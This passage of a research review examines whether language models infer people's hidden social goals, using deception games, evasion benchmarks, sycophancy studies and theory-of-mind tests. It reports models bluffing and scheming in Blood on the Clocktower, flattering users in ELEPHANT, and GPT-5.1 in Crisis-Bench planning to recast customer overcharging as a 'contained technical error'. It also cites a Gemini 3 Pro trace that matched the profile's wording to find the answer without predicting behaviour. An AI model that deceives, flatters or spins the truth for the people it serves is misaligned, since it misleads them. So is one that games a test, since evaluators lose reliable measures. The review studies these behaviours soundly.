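The model's play had improved, but its estimates of the opponent's next action were typically off by about 36 percentage points (root-mean-square error), compared with 23 for guessing 50% every time. The test covered only six matches, and it took the forecast from the model's relative confidence in two possible answers, which may not be what the model relies on in play.

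This weakness does not seem to be limited to small models. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions from recorded matches, and in 96.3% when Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent believed. In a separate test on 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had about twice the error of guessing the same value every time. GPT-5.4 can evidently use a correct belief much more easily than it can infer one.

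Supplying the belief gives away a large part of the answer, though. If a hider expects you to look on the left, the hider will probably go right, so you should look there. In the manager's case, this would be like telling a model that the manager thinks the director doubts her judgement, then asking why she brought up March.

### Having the information, stating it and acting on it

A model might also have useful information about an opponent that doesn't show up in its answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), looked for such information inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to predict a hidden fact of the game from the model's internal activity just before it chose a move. They also asked the model to state the same fact.

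The studies used three kinds of game. In repeated two-choice games, the hidden fact is usually the opponent's strategy. In a version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, it is another player's card. In The Chameleon, every player except the chameleon knows a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue. The chameleon has to give a clue that sounds informed, while the others try to prove they know the word without revealing it. The hidden facts are the word and the chameleon's identity.

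The probes beat the models' stated answers in four of the five comparisons, including the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which Sobotka and colleagues had to use a cruder method of reading the internal activity. A model that names the wrong player may therefore contain better information than its answer reflects. Any test that scores a model's stated reading of a person, including MISID, could miss this information.

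Sobotka and colleagues call what the probes recover "internal beliefs", but a probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not that it functions as a belief. To test whether the information affects behaviour, they altered the models' internal activity to suggest a different opponent. In the two-choice games, the models' moves shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, the result for gpt-oss 20B was around chance.

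The models also made poor use of the information they had. In about 95% of the two-choice games, they would have earned more by playing the best reply to the opponent's strategy that the probe recovered. That strategy is just how often the opponent picks each option, and a predictor trained directly on the record of past moves recovered it almost as well as the probe did. Keeping such a tally requires much less than understanding a person.

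Writing the recovered beliefs into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but didn't consistently improve their results. GPT-5.4, by contrast, improved a great deal when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's beliefs. It is unclear whether this is because GPT-5.4 is a stronger model, because the beliefs it received were correct while those recovered by a probe contain errors, or because the games were different.

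Both kinds of belief also became less consistent with Bayes' rule as a game went on. After each new piece of evidence, the rule requires this change:

change in ln(odds) = ln[P(evidence | goal A) ÷ P(evidence | goal B)]

In the earlier example, each of the manager's two remarks in front of the director should triple the odds of the image goal, which is how its probability reached 0.79. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the models' changes of belief followed those the rule requires. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the two-choice games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. The changes also tended to get smaller. If a model made only half the required change in log odds after the manager's second remark, it would reach 0.69 instead of 0.79. This would seriously hinder recognising status goals, since the evidence for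 them usually builds up over many remarks.

The strongest current models probably do better than most of those tested here. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had various models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Patel describes evil players scheming together in secret and bluffing on the spot, and good players pooling their reasoning to expose them, but also sees limits in the models' long-term strategy. Models that can do this can clearly use conversation to serve a hidden goal. The matches don't show how much of their success comes from inferring what particular opponents believe or want.

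### What the role card leaves out

Hidden goals are also easier to infer in a game because everyone knows that some players are hiding something, how many there are, and what they want. If three of twelve players are werewolves, an observer can start with a 25% probability that any given player is a werewolf and compare just two possibilities, that the player is one or isn't. At the manager's meeting, there may be no hidden goal, and an observer has to think of the possible goals before weighing them.

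Even perfect lie detection would be little help there. By the definitions that Kang, Huang and colleagues used, "I did flag this in March" is true if she remembers doing so. Speakers can pursue status and image goals using only true statements, by choosing which ones to make and when. Kang, Huang and colleagues warn that the certainty of labels in a game doesn't carry over to deception in real life.

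The role card doesn't cover everything a player wants. The experts on the Werewolf show were performing for an audience as well as playing for a side, and a most valuable player gets recognition that the rest of the winning team doesn't. A player who wants that recognition might choose a daring bluff over a safe vote because it looks brilliant. Someone who knew only the player's role would see the bluff as just an attempt to win.

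Recording players' reasons could fill part of this gap. *AVCORP* (2026) annotates Avalon conversations with players' reasons for what they say, including their beliefs about other players' beliefs. *InMind* (2025) provides 30 recordings of people playing Avalon, with notes on their strategy during the game and summaries afterwards. Most of the 11 models it tested relied on surface wording and missed the deeper strategy. Notes like these can explain why a player accused one opponent and not another if the reason was strategic, but a player who wanted to embarrass or impress a friend might well leave that out of the notes.

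Most games also end before a reputation can matter. A werewolf has to look innocent only until the last vote, after which the players reveal their roles. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* comes closer to ordinary life by having models play Avalon repeatedly, so how a player behaves in one game can affect how others treat them in the next. But players still get new roles each game, so their goals can change, while the manager will want the director's good opinion at the next meeting for the same reasons as at this one.

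## Can models see how people protect their image and steer the story?

Suppose the director asks the manager's rival, "Did you see the warning in March?" The rival answers, "We had a very full spring, and I'm proud of what the team shipped." He clearly avoided the question by moving to a more comfortable subject, but it's harder to tell why. He may want to look like a good leader, or to replace a story about an ignored warning with one about a busy, successful team. Or he may be shielding a junior colleague who read the warning and forgot to pass it on.

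Researchers have tested models thoroughly on whether and how speakers avoid questions, but very little on why.

### Presidents who don't quite answer

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect evasion in interviews with US presidents. Each system reads a question and the president's answer. In one task, it labels the answer as a clear reply, an ambivalent one or an open non-reply. In the other, it chooses among nine more specific labels. The score for each task is macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

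The winning team, TeleAI, scored 0.89 on clarity and 0.68 on the nine labels. Its lead over a simple approach is uncertain because the reported baselines differ. In Thomas and colleagues' March 2026 preprint, the best baseline, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 0.68 on both tasks. But *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) reports that the organisers later revised the baselines to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for the nine labels.

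Tran Tan and Dinh Thien also give separate scores for each label. Their best system used Grok-4-Fast, which reasoned before answering, and averaged 0.51 on 308 test questions.

| Clarity | Label | What the speaker does | F1, Grok-4-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information in the form requested | 0.73 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys the answer without stating it | 0.31 |
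| Ambivalent | General | Answers too vaguely | 0.32 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Answers only part of the question | 0.13 |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | 0.30 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Shifts the focus to a different point | 0.31 |
| Non-reply | Declining | Openly refuses to answer | 0.72 |
| Non-reply | Ignorance | Admits to not knowing | 0.82 |
| Non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | 1.00 |

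The scores for the rarest labels, such as "partial" and "clarification", rest on few examples, but overall the system clearly did well when speakers were open about not answering and badly when they seemed to be answering. It recognised only 19% of the dodges. Of those it missed, it labelled 26% as implicit answers and 22% as general ones. People who dodge a question usually want to seem responsive, and the system often found an answer where the annotators saw none. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suggest that step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to read a specific intent into vague political language.

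People find these boundaries difficult too. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system's main error was confusing ambivalent replies with clear ones, and that the human annotators disagreed over the same distinction.

For the clarity task, TeleAI first identified the evasion technique, then used it to derive the clarity label. It evidently helps to work out how someone avoided a question before deciding whether they did. Working out why might help further, but the competition had no labels for that.

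### Executives who sound cautious

*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested models on earnings calls, in which financial analysts question company executives. Answers were labelled direct, intermediate or fully evasive. On 1,000 human-labelled exchanges, Gemini 3 Flash scored a macro-F1 of 84.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.9%. Two people who labelled the same 100 exchanges agreed on 89 of them, so the models were close to the level of agreement between people.

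Ma and colleagues trained a small model, Eva-4B, for the task, raising its score from 34.3% to 84.9%. Because such a small model could learn it, the task probably depends more on comparing an answer with its question than on understanding what executives want.

About half of Eva-4B's errors were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, typically because the executive had hedged. An analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, and the executive answered, "We do expect it to occur soon." The answer was yes, but the model treated the vague timing as a sign of evasion. In the manager's meeting, a model that made this error would treat careful answers as evasive.

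Even a correct label can suggest the wrong motive. When an analyst asked for a preview of new products, the executive declined to reveal much. The correct label is "fully evasive", but the executive may have been keeping secrets from competitors, which has little to do with image. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies in competitive markets often avoid questions about their products.

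### The right label and an unknown goal

In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) applied the nine labels from the US interviews to 3,574 questions that five Romanian presidents answered between 2001 and 2026. Qwen3.6-35B had the highest macro-F1 on the nine labels, at 0.68, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.67. GPT-5.4 was the best language model on clarity, with 0.76. Chance-corrected agreement among three annotators was 0.84 on clarity and 0.68 on the nine labels, but only 0.36 on deflection.

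A correct label can leave out a lot, as one exchange shows. An interviewer asks whether forests are a matter of national security. The president replies that they are "a matter of national spirit" and that he is confident things will change for the better. The correct labels are "ambivalent" and "deflection", because he talks about forests but doesn't address the security question.

His reply could serve at least four goals. He may want to come across as a patriot who loves the country's forests (an image goal), or to turn a story about damage into one about recovery (a narrative goal). He may want to avoid committing to treat illegal logging as a security threat, with the spending that might require. Or he may think "national security" is the wrong term and be saying no politely. A model that answers "deflection" is marked correct whichever goal he had.

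As with the manager's remark, which of them is most likely depends on what else he could have said. For example, if his government had just refused money for forest patrols, a plain yes would have been awkward, so it would be more likely that he wanted to avoid a commitment.

Some answers labelled as evasive may not have been meant to evade. In the US data, the organisers split long questions into parts and labelled the answer to each part separately, so a president who forgot the last of three questions could be recorded as dodging it. Ștefan and Nisioi discarded multi-part questions from their Romanian data. This difference may partly explain why 55% of the Romanian answers were clear replies while about 60% of the American ones were ambivalent. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the labels as a definitive judgement of a speaker's honesty or intent.

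### Answering an attack on one's character

A speaker whose character is under attack has an obvious image to protect. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) compared how politicians and models respond, using 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character. Five models wrote replies to the same attacks. In one condition the model was simply a debater, and in the other it played the candidate under attack, with background from Wikipedia.

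They sorted the replies into three types. Suppose a candidate says that his opponent lacks the stamina to be president. She can give evidence that she has it, such as a demanding travel schedule (a rebuttal). She can argue that the accusation doesn't support his conclusion (an undercutter). Or she can call him a corrupt liar, which gives the audience a reason to distrust him without showing that she has stamina (a counterattack).

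| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Five models as debaters, average | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Five models as the candidate, average | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| – Gemini 3.0 Pro | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| – Grok 4.1 | 71% | 4% | 25% |
| – Gemini 2.5 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| – GPT 5.1 | 77% | 9% | 13% |
| – GPT 4.1 mini | 91% | 7% | 2% |

On average, the models counterattacked about half as often as the politicians. Gajewska and colleagues argue that safety training causes this by discouraging models from attacking anyone's character. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training, and the models differed widely from one another. With only 97 human replies, the politicians' underlying rate of counterattack could be from about 23 to 41%, a range that includes the rates of Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1. The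 sorting of replies is also uncertain because it was done by one human expert and two models, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, which were among the five being tested.

The study tests whether models produce a defence, which is only indirect evidence of what they can infer. A model might understand what an attack is meant to do and still not hit back, or it might deny every accusation without understanding any of them.

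An exchange from 1984 comes closer to testing inference. Ronald Reagan, then 73, had been asked whether he was too old for the job. He dealt with doubts about his age by joking that he would not exploit "my opponent's youth and inexperience" for political purposes. His opponent, Walter Mondale, saw what Reagan was doing and replied that he hadn't made the president's age an issue. Gemini 2.5 treated the joke as a serious accusation and praised youth as "fresh energy". It seems to have missed the joke's purpose, although it would have had little chance of inferring it if its prompt left out the question about Reagan's age.

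### Why people tell stories

Speakers also look after their image by telling stories about themselves. Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Social Story Frames*, list seven purposes that a story on social media can serve:

- showing who the teller is, as when someone describes turning down a lucrative job on principle;
- justifying or challenging a belief or social norm;
- clarifying what happened;
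- entertaining;
- releasing pent-up emotion;
- showing a need for emotional support;
- sharing an experience similar to someone else's.

They applied this list to 6,140 stories from Reddit. The purpose their models assigned most often was justifying or challenging a belief (40%), followed by clarifying what happened (14%), releasing emotion (14%), showing identity (10%) and entertaining (10%).

Two small Llama models did the labelling. The first wrote a sentence about why many readers in that community would think the author had told the story, and the second matched that sentence to the list. Mire and colleagues had trained the first on sentences written by GPT-4o and the second on labels chosen by GPT-4.1. In surveys, 278 people rated GPT-4o's sentences and 104 rated the first Llama model's. For both models, people judged the sentences plausible in at least 94% of ratings and somewhat or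 very likely in at least 78%. These figures cover ten kinds of inference, including readers' feelings and predictions as well as the teller's purpose.

GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.69 at matching sentences about purpose to the list, and the small model had 0.73. Each sentence already states a purpose, such as sharing a relatable experience, and the model only has to find the matching label, so these scores don't measure how well it recovers a purpose from a story. That harder task happens in the first step, where the only check is whether people find the result plausible.

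Plausibility is a weak standard for judging inferences about hidden goals, because several incompatible purposes can all be plausible. The people in the survey were also judging what readers would think, not what the teller wanted.

The labels on the list also describe tellers' goals as the tellers themselves would. "Clarifying what happened" covers correcting misunderstandings and adding missing details, which is how the manager would describe her remark about March. The label would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the detail she added puts the blame on someone else.

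### Hearing one side of a quarrel

People often tell a language model about a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They choose which details to include, so the model gets the version they want to present. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when each side gives its own version and asks this question.

Researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts whose authors had been cleared by readers. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. GPT-4o told both of them they were not in the wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Flash sided with the daughter both times.

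Eleven models judged each account separately, in tests between March and September 2025. On average, they approved of both sides in 48% of pairs.

| Model | Approved of both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |

The models may not detect how the teller has framed the story, or they may detect it but still favor answers that please the person they are talking to. The 48% result fits either explanation, and it could also come from general leniency. A model that approved of a random 69% of accounts would approve of both sides in about 48% of pairs (0.69 × 0.69), even if framing and flattery had no effect.

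To try to reduce the problem, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the user. If the models were mainly flattering the user, this should have made their verdicts much stricter. But GPT-4o's rate of approving both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. This fits the first reading, since the story still contained only what one side had chosen to tell. In longer replies, however, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o offered emotional validation to both sides fell from 69% to 29%. Whether the story is the user's own therefore seems to affect the comforting tone much more than the verdict.

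Data used to train models on human preferences support the same conclusion. In a sample of advice questions, 38% of preferred replies validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of rejected replies. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. Training on these data may therefore teach models to be comforting, but it doesn't obviously teach them to accept one-sided stories.

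Models may still be able to question a story. On posts where readers had judged the writer to be at fault, GPT-4o accepted the writer's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did. The gap shrank to 16 points when the prompt asked for two opposite perspectives. GPT-4o could apparently produce another side of the story but often didn't unless asked. This result doesn't clearly support either reading, because a model able to detect the framing may not have checked for it.

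The stories may also partly explain the result. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would endorse only one side of each conflict. But a one-sided account can mislead a fair-minded person too, and GPT-4o may have made some of the wrongdoers sound more innocent than they were. It would be better to ask the model first what the teller probably left out, then who was at fault. If the model named the omission and still approved, sycophancy would be a likelier explanation than being misled.

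### Questions with a story built in

Questions can also assume an account of events. If the manager asks the team, "When did everyone realise that my warning had been ignored?", anyone who answers with a date accepts that the warning was ignored. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models loaded questions like this in German. One was whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD party did not support permanent border controls between EU countries. The party does support them, so a good answer would correct that assumption.

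| Model | Accepted the false claim | Rejected it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 38.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 20.7% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 10.4% | 25.5% |

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Lachenmaier and colleagues also tested whether the models could answer direct questions about each fact. They asked six times per fact, three times in a form where the right answer was yes and three times where it was no. Even when GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it rejected the false claim in all three attempts at the loaded question only 53% of the time.

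Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models copy the human habit of avoiding disagreement to save other people's face. On direct questions, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 63.6% of the time when it was no. Mistral showed a similar gap, and Llama showed almost none. The pattern supports the idea that something other than ignorance causes these errors, but a simple bias towards saying yes, unrelated to saving face, would also produce it.

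The study doesn't show whether the models recognised a narrative goal, because a false claim in a question doesn't prove that the person asking has one. A voter may just have mixed up two parties.

### Testing narrative control directly

None of these studies has a model identify which account of events a speaker wants others to accept and then checks the answer against the speaker's known aim. The evasion tests come closest in subject matter, but their answer keys cover only the technique used. ELEPHANT and the loaded questions measure whether models go along with an account, not whether they recognise an attempt to make them accept it.

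Models can describe their own narrative goals. In *Crisis-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.1 handles public relations for a company that has overcharged about 47,000 borrowers. Before writing its response, it notes that it intends to recast the overcharging as "a contained technical error" and avoid admitting any deliberate misconduct. The exercise tests how well a model manages a reputation, but researchers could adapt it to test inference by showing another model only the public statement and asking what its author wanted people to believe.

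They would also need statements from companies that really had made a contained technical error, so that a model couldn't succeed just by treating every statement as suspect.

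## Why does a list of beliefs, desires and emotions miss the larger goal?

Suppose a model infers the manager's mental-state profile perfectly. She believes that nobody acted on the warning she gave in March. She wants the fault fixed, intends to mention the warning, feels irritated, and knows that the director is listening. All of this is true in two different versions of the meeting.

In one version, the director will soon put either her or her rival in charge of the next product, and she has mentioned March at the last two meetings the director attended. She wants the director to value her judgement above her rival's, which is a status goal.

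In the other version, she is leaving the company in two weeks and doesn't care who gets the job. The company's lawyers have started asking who knew about the fault, and she has never brought up March in a meeting before. She has a narrative goal, because she wants the accepted account to be that she passed the warning on.

The two managers would behave differently a minute later. If the director says, "Thanks, but let's keep March out of the minutes," the one who wants the job can cheerfully agree, because the director has already heard her point. The one thinking of the lawyers will object. Nobody could predict a manager's reaction from the profile alone, because it leaves out the audience she has in mind, her relationship with her rival, what she said at earlier meetings and how far ahead she is looking.

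### Four possible explanations

A profile can therefore lack the information needed to infer a larger goal. But models might also miss such goals for other reasons, and each reason leads to different predictions.

| What may go wrong | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| The profile leaves out needed information | People who see only the profile fail too, and extra context helps |
| Models get little practice with larger goals | Models do well on familiar kinds of question and improve with examples of larger goals |
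| Models lose evidence that is spread over a conversation | Scores fall as the relevant remarks get further apart |
| Models don't reason well from the states they infer | Models fail even with a correct profile that is enough for a person |

More than one of these could be true.

### What the tests cover

Two broad tests show which mental states researchers usually ask models about. In *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions covering 31 abilities. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) produced 8,513 questions covering 36 abilities and gave them to 22 models. Both teams took their categories from a framework that psychologists created to classify tests for young children, which may be why neither test covers office politics.

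| Category | Questions in ToMBench | Questions in CogToM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 882 | 2,071 |
| Non-literal communication (irony, lies, jokes, gaffes) | 748 | 878 |
| Emotion | 420 | 1,490 |
| Intention | 340 | 1,303 |
| Knowledge | 290 | 1,093 |
| Desire | 180 | 944 |
| Perception | – | 734 |

Neither test has a category for status, image or narrative control. In a typical CogToM question, a thrill-seeker screams on a roller coaster while a friend sits with eyes tightly shut, and the task is to identify how each feels.

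Some questions do go beyond identifying a belief, desire or emotion. In 116 of CogToM's questions, one person wants something that another doesn't, and the model has to choose an effective way to persuade the other person. Another 110 are about characters who exaggerate or pretend to be weak to get what they want. Together with the stories about flattery and jealousy, these make up a little over 9% of the test. ToMBench also has 100 persuasion questions, which people found the hardest of its eight tasks, scoring 70%. Even in these questions, the goal can be short-lived, such as getting a friend to come to the park.

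GPT-5.1 also had some trouble with the persuasion questions. It drafted most of CogToM's questions and answers, and pairs of human annotators then answered the questions independently. On persuasion, the two annotators always agreed with each other, but they disagreed with GPT-5.1 on 17% of the questions. On each of the other four desire tasks, at least one annotator agreed with it at least 99% of the time. GPT-5.1 was apparently better at recognising what people want than at judging how to influence them.

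The tests are mostly about immediate states, so a weakness with larger goals could go unnoticed. Training data might cause such a weakness, though the evidence is thin. Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 beat people on false-belief stories because so many examples exist and they follow a template. By the same reasoning, models would do worse on status because few exercises about it come with answers. But novels and advice columns are full of people competing for status, and models presumably learn from plenty of both.

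Models also find some immediate states hard to infer. Tong and colleagues report scores mostly between 80 and 95% for emotion and desire, but a median of only about 20% for perception, such as what someone sees from another position. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions and 62% on a task about how people's knowledge depends on what they have seen. This weakness could also make larger goals harder to infer, since an observer of the meeting has to track who heard the manager's remark.

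### Losing evidence along the way

The deception games gave some support to the idea that models lose evidence over time, because the models' changes of belief strayed further from Bayes' rule as a game went on. ToMBench probably doesn't add to that support, though it seems to. When Chen, Wu and colleagues gave credit for a story only if a model answered every question about it correctly, the gap between people and the best model grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points. They conclude that models struggle to understand whole scenes.

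However, as with the palace drama, ordinary accuracy on single questions can explain the result. If each story had two independent questions, people, who average 85.4% on single questions, would get both right 72.9% of the time. The best model, which averages 75.3%, would do so 56.7% of the time, a gap of 16.2 points. The stories had between one and six questions, so the exact match is partly luck, but a wider gap isn't evidence that combining information is especially difficult.

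### Forecasting from a profile alone

*DialToM*, from April 2026, allows a more direct comparison of the explanations because it separates inferring mental states from reasoning with them. Models answer two kinds of question about excerpts of roughly 200 words from counselling sessions, emotional-support chats and the charity conversations described earlier.

- **Inference:** the model reads an excerpt and chooses which of four statements describes one of the speaker's mental states. The six kinds are belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust in the other person.
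- **Forecasting:** the model sees a profile with one statement of each kind, but no conversation. It chooses which of four continuations came next.

GPT-4o wrote the profiles and the wrong continuations, which are on much the same topic as the real continuation. Human checkers then removed questions with unclear answers, leaving 999 inference questions and 523 forecasting questions. The table shows eight of the 14 models, with scores averaged over the three kinds of conversation. Guessing would score 25%.

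| Model | Inference | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 9.9% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 68.0% | 6.1% |

Twelve of the 14 models averaged below 25% on forecasting, although most of them were very good at inference.

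Only two people tried the forecasting questions. A professional counsellor answered 20 of them, all from counselling sessions, and got every one right. One of the researchers, an expert in this kind of dialogue, got 16 right, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The expert score of 100% is therefore based on one person's 20 answers. The counsellor's accuracy on a longer test might be as low as 83%, which would still be far above nearly all the models' scores.

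The counsellor saw only the profiles, so the profiles must have contained enough information to answer those 20 questions. This counts against missing information as the reason models failed at this task. The models can't have lost track of a long conversation either, because the task didn't include one. The result favours the explanation that models reason poorly from mental states, even correct ones. *DialToM* also cites two other tests, SimpleToM and RecToM, in which models inferred mental states better than they predicted behaviour, even when given the whole story or conversation.

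None of the questions is designed to test a status or image goal. The counsellor could predict from six statements how a counselling session would continue, but nobody could predict from the two managers' profiles how each manager would continue a conversation, because the profiles are identical.

### Why the forecasting scores are so low

A model that couldn't reason from a profile should score about 25% by guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 10%, so something must have drawn it towards the wrong continuations. One possibility is their style, because GPT-4o wrote both the profiles and the wrong continuations, while the right ones are transcripts of people talking.

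In one question, the profile describes a young client who wants to fit in with friends at parties but feels conflicted about drinking. In the real continuation, the counsellor asks whether friends might like the client less without alcohol, and the client says, "I guess, I mean, since it's just there." In one invented continuation, the counsellor asks whether peer pressure makes it hard to refuse a drink, and the client says it sometimes does. The invented version fits the profile about as well, arguably better. The human checkers also found it harder to confirm the real continuations than to rule out the invented ones, although the test kept only the questions that passed their check.

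Another experiment shows that the models weren't ignoring the profiles. The researchers replaced some profiles with contradictory ones, so that no continuation fitted, and added "none of the above" as an option. Mistral 3.2 24B chose it 81 to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of conversation. With the original profiles, where a continuation did fit, it wrongly chose "none of the above" at most 1% of the time. So this model could tell when behaviour contradicted the mental states, but it scored only 6% on forecasting, where it had to choose the best of several continuations that all fitted fairly well. That is a narrower problem than being unable to reason from mental states, but an observer faces the same problem with the manager, whose remark fits several goals.

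Missing information may still contribute to the failures. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% with the profile alone, 42.9% with a summary of the conversation added, and 65.0% with the full conversation. *DialToM* attributes the improvement to clues about the topic, though the conversation could also have helped the model understand the speaker. GPT-5 scored only 22.5% with the full conversation, so missing context can't be the main reason it failed.

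Gemini 3 Pro's score of 83.5% shows that a model can pass the test. When the researchers added Gemini's written reasoning to the prompt, with references to the answer options masked, Mistral 3.2 24B's score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. But the reasoning of a model that is usually right can reveal the answer without naming it.

One of Gemini 3 Pro's published reasoning traces also suggests that it sometimes answered without predicting what the person would do. The model wrote that in datasets of this kind the profile is usually an interpretation of the correct passage, then looked for the continuation that mirrored the profile's wording. This works well on the test, but it wouldn't help predict what the manager will say next. It is unclear how often the model did this.

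The high inference scores also warrant some caution. Three crowd workers answered 900 of those questions and averaged between 24 and 32%, about what guessing would give. They weren't guessing, though, because their wrong answers were nearly always the same. *DialToM* attributes this to tempting wrong options. Still, it is odd that most models easily pass a test of everyday mindreading that ordinary readers fail.

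In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern and used beliefs more easily than it inferred them. The tasks may explain the difference, since a profile is compatible with many next lines, while a hide-and-seek player's belief leaves little doubt about the best move.

### Does a model have one theory or many habits?

People can use the same knowledge of minds to predict behaviour and to infer the mental states behind it. Someone who expects an ambitious manager to mention her successes in front of the director can also suspect ambition when a manager does so. Psychologists call this knowledge a causal model because it represents how mental states cause behaviour, and inverse planning depends on it. A language model without such a model might correctly predict what an ambitious manager would say but fail to infer ambition from her words.

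*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) looked for a causal model in GPT-4o. In the first set of stories, a character who wants some fruit stands next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the character may be wrong about which. GPT-4o predicted where the character would go for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents. Its answers best matched a model of a rational person who weighs beliefs, desires and distance. However, the task was easy, because the box was the right answer 85% of the time.

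The second set had the same logical structure but used films instead of fruit. The character chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. A general understanding of minds should produce matching answers in the two settings, with correlations close to 1.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the fruit and film stories |
|---|---|
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
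| The character's action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |

Desires carried over worst between the two versions, and a social goal is a kind of desire. But the comparison is a little unfair, because walking fifty steps is a much smaller sacrifice than waiting another 85 minutes, so a sensible person might answer the two versions somewhat differently.

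Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's predictions agreed with its explanations. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer from an action, given its own predictions about what people would do, and compared this with what it did infer. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025), reports no positive correlation between the two in the fruit stories. In the film stories, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

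A more lenient check tested whether GPT-4o would predict the action it was explaining from the mental state it had inferred. In the film stories, it did so 81% to 89% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that the predictions and explanations are unrelated, although agreement is easier because many mental states can lead to the same action. The study also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but haven't shown that they do.

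*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It examines whether models use the same internal parts for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to understand what someone means in context. Across 48 open models, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. The correlation alone proves little, because stronger models tend to do better at everything, but theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did.

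The team then looked inside 20 of the models. They compared internal activity on pairs of question types. For example, one question could be where Tom will look for keys that someone moved while he was out, and the other what departure time an outdated bus schedule shows. Both involve false information, but only the question about Tom involves a false belief. The researchers selected the units, or individual components of this activity, that responded most differently to the two types, up to 1% of all units.

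Switching these units off lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and did more harm than switching off the same number of units that responded alike to both types. Scores on basic language tests didn't clearly fall. However, the team had predicted more harm to pragmatics than to basic language, and the results didn't clearly show this. The models also got worse at tracking objects as they change place, so the shared parts may do something more general than reasoning about minds. Switching off the units found using questions about a speaker's intent, the questions closest to the manager's case, didn't have the predicted effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

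These results are compatible. A model could use the same units to predict and to explain behaviour and still give inconsistent answers. The two teams also studied different models.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the wider dispute comes from confusing two questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They imagine a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether children and animals recognise their own reflection, but it wouldn't recognise itself. They argue that most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most claims against are about computation.

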